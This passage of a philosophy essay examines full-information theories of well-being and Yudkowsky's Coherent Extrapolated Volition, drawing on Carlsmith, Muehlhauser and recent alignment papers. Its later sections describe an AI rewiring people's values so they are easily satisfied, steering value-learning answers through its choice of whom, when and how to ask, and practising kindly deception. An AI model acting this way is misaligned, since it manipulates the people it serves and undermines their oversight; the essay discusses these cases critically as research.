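In a review for BEARS, an online review service, Sobel explains that full-information theorists are trying to say what makes the lives of ordinary, uninformed people go better or worse, not to construct an agent who chooses her own good perfectly. So it doesn't matter to them if the informed self is too weak-willed to act on her own preferences, even though an informed self sounds like someone who is good at making choices. Sobel thinks that a worry about weakness of will probably turned Sidgwick away from the theory, and that it wasn't a good reason.

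If informed preferences are only evidence, disagreement between informed selves is no more puzzling than disagreement between witnesses. Suppose that two lives seem equally likely to be the better one, and that each informed self has a 70 per cent chance of identifying it, independently of the others. If three selves all choose the same life, the probability that they are right is

0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 ÷ 0.370 ≈ 0.93

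If they split two to one, the probability that the majority is right falls to 0.7. Greenie's selves wouldn't be independent, since they all began as Greenie and may share her blind spots, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than this. But a majority opinion would still be worth having, and a split vote wouldn't have to mean that the lives weren't comparable.

The theorist can also allow for bias. If an informed self has acquired a taste for bullying by living a bully's life, her approval of bullying counts for little, just as a doctor ignores the reading of a thermometer left on a radiator. The original theory didn't allow this, because it had no separate fact for her preferences to misrepresent. The river and kiwi cases are straightforward too. Sewage is bad for the man whatever he or anyone else wants, and the pleasure of eating a kiwi could be good for a woman who has never heard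 of one.

The theorist then has to say what the preferences are evidence of. Lin rejects subjectivism and is inclined to accept an objective-list theory, on which there are several basic goods and at least one doesn't depend essentially on what a person favours. He argues that nearly all existing subjectivist theories have implausible implications about newborn infants. Appealing to an informed self seems unlikely to help. A newborn who understood every life open to her would be nothing like a newborn, and it is hard to believe that milk and warmth are good for a baby because of what such a person would want.

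Lin thinks that something like getting what one wants, or achieving one's goals, probably belongs on the list of basic goods. Greenie's success in protecting the environment could therefore be good for her partly because she cares about it. A theorist could still use informed preferences to find out what else belongs on the list. If well-informed people nearly always want friendship, knowledge, enjoyment and some control over their own lives, that is a reason to include those things. It may also be possible to explain why human beings respond to them. The theorist can then look directly at how much friendship and enjoyment a life contains, without having to imagine anyone living a thousand lives.

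However, an objective list may include goods that a person feels nothing for. If achievement is on the list, writing might be good for Samia, the unhappy journalist. Theorists can avoid this by borrowing Hawkins's requirement that a person respond positively to a good while she has it. This requirement doesn't mention an informed self, whose remaining role would be to predict whether the bank clerk would enjoy being a vet after six years of training.

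## Extrapolating human preferences for an AI to act on

Even if informed preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, someone has to find out what those preferences are, and nobody can live a thousand lives to do it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving this task to an AI far more capable than any human being. He expected any list of moral principles that its programmers wrote to leave out something important. Instead, the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and then act on those wishes where they agree. He called these shared wishes the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, or CEV.

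To *extrapolate* a person's wishes is to work out what she would want after a specified series of changes, starting from who she is now. Railton specified the end state, in which the person has full information and makes no errors of reasoning, whereas an extrapolation specifies the changes and can stop after any of them. Nobody has built an AI that extrapolates people's wishes in this way, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, treats it as much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

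### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky illustrates "knew more" with Fred, who wants a diamond and can have one of two boxes. Fred thinks the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A and his *volition* is box B. He gives four reasons why handing over box A wouldn't help Fred. Fred would be happier with box B. If he got box A, he would later wish he had chosen B, but he wouldn't regret getting B. He wanted the box with the diamond and named A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

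Fred lacks only corrective information, so all four reasons favour box B. They do not all favour the city for the woman who moved there from her village and came to prefer it. She will be glad of whichever choice she makes, so regret favours neither. She had made no mistake about the city, so only her happiness might still favour it.

Yudkowsky sees that Fred's case is easy. He then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code Fred would want a powerful AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Along the way he would give up many of his people's beliefs, and small accidents might lead him to write quite different programs. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of these later Freds.

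### Distance, spread and muddle

Three terms in the essay describe how far anyone should trust an extrapolated wish. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to her, but only after a long education. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that a man has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the man would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.

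Lonnie's wish for clear fluids is a short distance from his craving for milk. The village woman's later love of the city seems to be at a medium distance, since it would strike her as obvious after ten years there. It would seem obvious because her values had changed, whereas a student who finds a result obvious after working through a difficult proof has only learned something. Distance measures how much would have to happen to a person before she agreed, so it doesn't distinguish learning a fact from acquiring a new concern.

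Yudkowsky thinks that people who help each other should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at this kind of extrapolation and too fond of interfering for their friends' own good. Yudkowsky allows an AI to extrapolate further, but suggests that distance and spread should weaken the case for "do this" much faster than the case for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it might justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

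This is a sensible way to treat a transformed self. A woman's devout future self couldn't send her into a convent, but she might keep the convent from closing. The precaution protects people less when they have few options. If the army and the convent are the woman's only options, "don't join the army" sends her to the convent as surely as an order would. While revising the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rule belonged to a picture of a good society and perhaps not to the AI's starting instructions.

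The essay also allows for changes of value that the person herself would ask for. In another example, Fred intends to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but an AI that could inspect his mind would find that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Fred need not have been wrong about Steve. The extrapolation follows his ideal, much as Beaulieu's blunt woman could follow her admiration for her gentle aunt.

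Yudkowsky has a good argument for going beyond what people would approve in advance. He imagines an American of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists, he thinks, would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition had been a mistake. An AI built in 1800 that allowed only changes people would welcome beforehand would have preserved the prejudices of 1800. Some of the progress since then came from correcting false beliefs about black people, and an extrapolation could include those corrections without changing anyone's values, but they probably don't explain all of the progress. However, the change also helped to produce the people who now approve of it, as a nudge can.

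He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acted on it. But he expects any much better future to contain something that would horrify people today, so a judge who rejected everything horrifying would reject that future too.

### Replacing a person's beliefs and rerunning the model

Years after the essay, its author described a more exact procedure. The AI watches a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. Within the model, it separates what she values for its own sake from what she believes about the world. It then replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and reruns the model to see what she would choose. Arbital gives an everyday example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice, but he finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, because she would have asked for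 it if she had seen inside.

The operation works well for the woman who takes a glass of bleach for water. Let V stand for her basic values, which include quenching her thirst and staying alive, and let B stand for beliefs:

choice(V, B of the woman) = drink what is in the glass

choice(V, B of the AI) = fetch water from the kitchen

V is the same in both lines, so the second choice is still hers in a clear sense. The AI can learn that she wouldn't want to drink bleach without making her drink it, even in a simulation.

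With the eighteen-year-old who could enter a convent or join the army, V doesn't stay the same. Suppose the AI can predict how she would rate each life on a scale of 0 to 10, depending on which values she had:

| Values in the model | Convent | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at eighteen | 6 | 5 |
| Hers after a life in the convent | 9 | 2 |
| Hers after a life in the army | 1 | 8 |

If the AI runs the model with her values at eighteen, it recommends the convent by a small margin. But her 6 depends on what she imagines prayer to be like. To correct that, the AI has to give the model an accurate impression of a nun's prayers, which, if Sobel is right, she could get only by living as a nun. Living as a nun would change her values to those in the second row, so the AI would have altered the values it was trying to preserve. The table has no row for a woman who knows what both lives are like and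 still has the values she had at eighteen.

The AI could keep her values fixed and add only reports, such as that she would rate the convent 9 after thirty years there. The extrapolation then depends on how much she cares now about coming to love something she doesn't yet love, and she may never have thought about that.

Yudkowsky prefers to use a person's present values to judge her future experiences, including how much it matters that some new desire gets satisfied. He doesn't want the fact that heroin would make him crave heroin to count as a reason for giving it to him. This approach handles the heroin case, as Railton's theory did, but he admits that it leaves another difficulty. The model must represent the care a person has for her future self without simply adopting that future self's desires, and he doesn't claim to know how to build one that does.

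The 2004 essay describes a much less targeted procedure. Yudkowsky says the AI should approximate what a person would believe if someone inserted new knowledge into her mind, had her think for a year, and then let her grow up for fifty more. An eighteen-year-old would be nearly seventy by the end. Quoidbach and colleagues found that people's values change over a single decade, and a simulated half-century would have to include particular friends, illnesses and jobs. The AI would have to choose these or pick them at random, and either way it would do more than replace her beliefs.

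Separating values from beliefs can also fail for trivial choices, because people's preferences may not reflect consistent values. Arbital describes someone who picks onions over pineapple on her pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No set of values produces all three choices, because onions would have to be worth more than themselves.

An AI could still help her by letting her choose from all three at once, or by making sure that none of the toppings is poisonous and leaving the rest to her. It could also work out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. Arbital adds that if her answer would vary a great deal with how the AI explained the circularity, the AI should go back to one of the simpler kinds of help. Velleman's complaint about films and memoirs applies here too, but going back to simpler help is a reasonable answer to it because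 little depends on the choice of toppings.

### Estimating instead of defining

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson think an AI that extrapolates a person's wishes can be useful despite errors that would refute a full-information theory. The theory tries to say what it is for something to be good for her, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. The AI only needs a reasonably accurate method of finding out what is good for her. Such a method can be useful even if it is slightly wrong, like a kitchen thermometer that reads a degree too high.

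The reply works if something other than her wishes makes a life good for her, as objective-list theories hold, because the AI can then be approximately right about what is good for her. But if her good is whatever her informed self would want for her, and Rosati is right that no informed self could have a settled character, the AI has nothing to estimate, however much computing power it has.

The proposal was also probably never just a method of estimation. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky says he would take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". Arbital pairs CEV with a theory about the meaning of "right", on which a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealized version of herself would want. Anyone who accepts that theory is defining what is right as well as estimating it, so the objections to the definition apply.

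The case for tolerating error is most convincing on large, simple questions. Yudkowsky describes CEV as a kind of emergency first aid for civilization. He thinks an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated people would agree on some proposition could be accurate enough to act on it. The AI would act where people's wishes agree and leave them alone elsewhere. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed, a mistake about one woman's feelings for convents does no harm, because the AI would not choose her career.

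However, agreement between extrapolated people is only as reliable as the process that produced it. If the AI had included ten years of smoking in everybody's simulated upbringing, they would strongly agree that cigarettes are important. A designer would spot that, but would find it harder to spot a subtler effect shared by all the simulated lives, such as the effect of living for a very long time or of knowing that one is much cleverer than the original person.

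### A parliament of extrapolated selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson also sketch how the AI could handle someone whose possible selves disagree. The AI extrapolates many versions of her, starting from different times in her life and following different paths. It then gives some of them seats in a parliament, where they vote on her options and make trades. Muehlhauser and Williamson adapted the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested a parliament of moral theories for people who are unsure which theory is true.

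They conclude that the model avoids three of Sobel's four objections. It gives the many voices a procedure for reaching a decision. Each version lives only her own life, so nobody has to forget one life and recover it later, which avoids both the distorted memories and the risk of madness. They are less sure about Sobel's objection that the informed self might think the actual person better off dead, since members of the parliament could think so too. They concede that no member will have the experience to compare her own life with all the others, but hope the members will together know enough for the AI's purposes.

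Having a procedure is not the same as having an answer. Suppose three versions of the eighteen-year-old hold seats, and each has lived a different life:

| Version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | convent | army | teaching |
| Soldier | army | teaching | convent |
| Teacher | teaching | convent | army |

The convent beats the army by two votes to one, because the nun and the teacher prefer it. The army beats teaching because the nun and the soldier prefer it, and teaching beats the convent because the soldier and the teacher prefer it. Every life therefore loses to another, although each version has consistent preferences. If the parliament votes on two lives and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the order decides the winner. Starting with the convent and the army leads to teaching, and starting with the army and teaching leads to the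 convent. A Borda count produces a tie, with three points for each life.

Trading doesn't help here either. If the nun and the teacher settle on the convent, the soldier gets her last choice. The soldier can then offer to support teaching, which gives the teacher her first choice and the soldier her second. That leaves the nun with her last choice, so she can offer the soldier the army. The teacher can then offer the nun the convent, which returns them to the first agreement.

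Trades work better when the versions of a person care about different things. If the nun cares most about an hour of prayer each morning and the soldier about hard physical work, they can agree on a life that has both. But part of what made the convent good for the nun was never having wanted anything else, and a compromise can't include a portion of that.

The best response to a cycle may be to treat it as a sign that the AI shouldn't choose. Yudkowsky insists that an AI shouldn't force an answer when a person's or a population's wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable. It should leave the matter open, ask a programmer or shut itself down. An AI that found a cycle in the three versions' preferences could therefore reasonably conclude that it shouldn't choose for her. This is good advice about how an AI should behave, but it doesn't settle which life is best for her.

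The designers also have to decide which versions of a person sit in the parliament. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of someone's possible lives would drive her mad, a random selection could fill the parliament with mad versions of her. Choosing versions by how likely each life is would tend to produce a parliament that recommends whatever the person was going to do anyway. If the woman in the village would probably stay there, most of the seats would go to versions of her who had stayed.

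The rules for bargaining can give power to the worst members. Arbital reports a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in Bostrom's original version, where each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that one member in a hundred sincerely wants to make things terrible for the others, and that a terrible outcome is 100 times as bad as a good one is good. If a good outcome is worth 1 and an empty one 0, another member can expect at most this from a breakdown:

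0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The others would therefore be better off accepting an empty outcome than letting the bargaining fail, so the one hostile member can demand nearly everything. Cederborg was concerned with a parliament of different people, but versions of one person can be hostile too, like the informed self who was disgusted by the gay man he used to be, or one who despised the ordinary woman's life and wanted it to end. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use this starting point. Other starting points may avoid the problem, but whoever picks one is deciding how much a version who hates the actual person can impose on her.

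Finally, the simulated versions may themselves be people. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could often predict people without creating new ones, as he does when he imagines what a friend would say. He accepts that ruling out conscious simulations might limit the accuracy of its predictions about individuals and introduce systematic biases.

That limit would apply just where the parliament needs accuracy. If the simulated nun feels devotion, she can tell the others what it is like, but the AI has then created a woman, put her through sixty years of someone else's possible life and perhaps switched her off after the vote. Including a version who had lost her children would mean causing that grief in order to ask about it. If the simulated nun feels nothing and the AI merely computes what a nun would say, nobody has been harmed, but the parliament gets its information only by report. Someone who agrees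 with Tupa that reports are enough can accept this, but Sobel can't.

### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks a person has to choose which of her hypothetical selves to listen to, and his doubts about idealization go beyond the design of a parliament. He compares people with an imaginary robot whose only goal, making paperclips, is written into one part of its program. An engineer could make the robot much better informed and check that the goal was still there, but nobody would need to idealize the robot to find out what it valued. People have no separate part that holds their values, which are mixed up with their habits and beliefs. The theorist hopes idealization will produce clear values that people don't yet have, so he can't test the procedure by checking whether it preserved them.

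Carlsmith asks what he should think of a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, in which light bounces between tiny machines that compute something he has no concepts for. When he asks whether any of this is conscious, the being says that the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands, but the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, he would agree if he went through the process that produced the being, but he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or turned into a stranger with odd tastes.

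The alien science makes the case vivid but isn't essential to it. A novel could raise the same problem if it tended to turn its readers into egoists, even though it contained no falsehoods or bad arguments. Suppose an altruist learns that it would do this to her. If her extrapolation includes reading the novel, she becomes an egoist who thinks it opened her eyes; otherwise, she remains an altruist who thinks it is a kind of brainwashing. Replacing her beliefs with true ones doesn't settle whether she should read it, because she already has a true belief about what it would do.

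Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for idealizing a person's preferences. The first is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks. Full information is the obvious candidate, but people might absorb the same facts in different orders and end up with different values. The second is to use the procedures the person favours now, as Yudkowsky does when he extrapolates people towards who they wish they were. But her wishes about that may conflict too, and it isn't obvious why a wish about her wishes should outrank an ordinary one. She may also favour a bad procedure, such as one that fixes all her opinions immediately. The third is to use the procedures she would favour after idealization, which is circular. Carlsmith notes that a procedure that brainwashed her into wanting paperclips could easily leave her approving of that procedure.

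The extrapolation also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of someone could think about a question for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think about it for a million and catch the mistakes the ten had made.

Carlsmith still finds informed selves useful. Most of the versions of himself that he could plausibly become would agree that he shouldn't spend his life eating bricks, and he is happy to defer to them about that. When he imagines a whole civilization of his own copies, free to explore and improve themselves, he trusts the early ones a good deal and the later ones less as they grow stranger. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that distance should weaken a recommendation. But Carlsmith leaves the weighting to the person herself, and an AI that worked out her decision in advance would be taking that over.

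Several recent papers share his doubt that extrapolation leads to a single result. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that humanity has no hidden goal for an AI to discover, because people's moralities don't rest on a shared core. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own programme, which aims at human flourishing, but doesn't assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so that nobody can use it without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish can override. This floor would rule out kindly deception, which an AI following CEV would practise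 if it concluded that people's idealized selves approved of it.

### An AI that changes the wishes it is following

The AI discussed so far only predicts changes in people, but an AI that acts on people's wishes, or just talks to them, also causes changes. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that if a powerful machine were told to satisfy human desires, the easiest way might be to rewire people so that they wanted nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning against an AI that ensures "our values are fulfilled by changing our values". They recommend basing the machine's goals on idealized preferences instead, which would prevent this if the AI extrapolated from people as they were before it influenced them.

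An AI could also influence people's answers by less drastic methods, which would be harder to notice. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers an AI that learns its values by asking people questions but prefers to learn some values over others. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired or phrase a question ambiguously, even if everything it told them was true. Brandt's ban on using evaluative language or the therapist's prestige wouldn't prevent this, because the AI would influence the answers through its choice of whom, when and how to ask.

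*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the worry to systems with no hidden aims. It argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with an AI, so the AI isn't simply uncovering preferences they already had. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that has shaped their judgement can score as well as one that respects it. Using a snapshot of their preferences from before the conversation avoids this problem, but the snapshot may misrepresent commitments they would stand by over a longer period. This is a small, practical version of the dilemma about the village and the city, with the AI in the role of the city.

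*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gave people the same moral scenarios at different times and found that, on average, they changed their response about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. For several participants, the models fitted to their decisions also shifted considerably, and the models' predictions got worse over time. The paper says an AI should follow legitimate changes in moral reasoning and ignore those due to inattention or bias, but it presents telling them apart as an unsolved problem.

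The figures suggest that comparing an extrapolation with the person's own answers is an unreliable way to check it. If an AI's better-informed version of someone disagreed with her on one scenario in ten, that would be no more often than many people disagree with their own earlier answers. The figures don't show that information caused any of the changes. Some participants may have thought harder the second time, and others may have rushed.

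Other researchers use language models to predict individual choices. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) gave four models a person's answers to five questions about home heating, and details such as age, income, type of home and attitudes to the environment, then had them predict the answer to a sixth question. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people chose between actions in moral dilemmas or between films, and a system inferred what mattered to them on ten dimensions, such as respect for tradition or a film's emotional depth. In one condition, the system put its three main inferences into plain language, and the person kept or removed each one. The experiment tests whether this feedback improves the system's predictions and whether people endorse the result.

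Letting people strike out an inference keeps the system at what Yudkowsky would call a short distance, and it gives the actual self the authority Rosati wanted her to have. But both experiments test predictions against choices people make as they are, while an AI that predicts informed preferences has to be right about choices people haven't made, with knowledge they don't have. Researchers could test some of these predictions by having a model predict how a householder would choose after learning the running costs of a heat pump, then telling her the costs and seeing what she chooses. This would work because learning the costs is unlikely to change what she wants out of life.

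A comparable test for the convent and the army would need the same woman to live both lives from the same starting point. Researchers could follow thousands of nuns and soldiers who had resembled her at eighteen, and a model trained on their histories might predict very accurately how she would feel after thirty years of either life. Its accuracy would be evidence about the numbers in the second and third rows of the table, but not about which row to use.

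An AI that kept to a minimum standard of honesty could tell the village woman that she would probably come to love the city, and that by then she would no longer care about knowing everybody she met. It could then leave the decision to her. She might find the forecast tempting or appalling. Either way, she would be deciding with her own values, unless hearing the forecast had already begun to change them.
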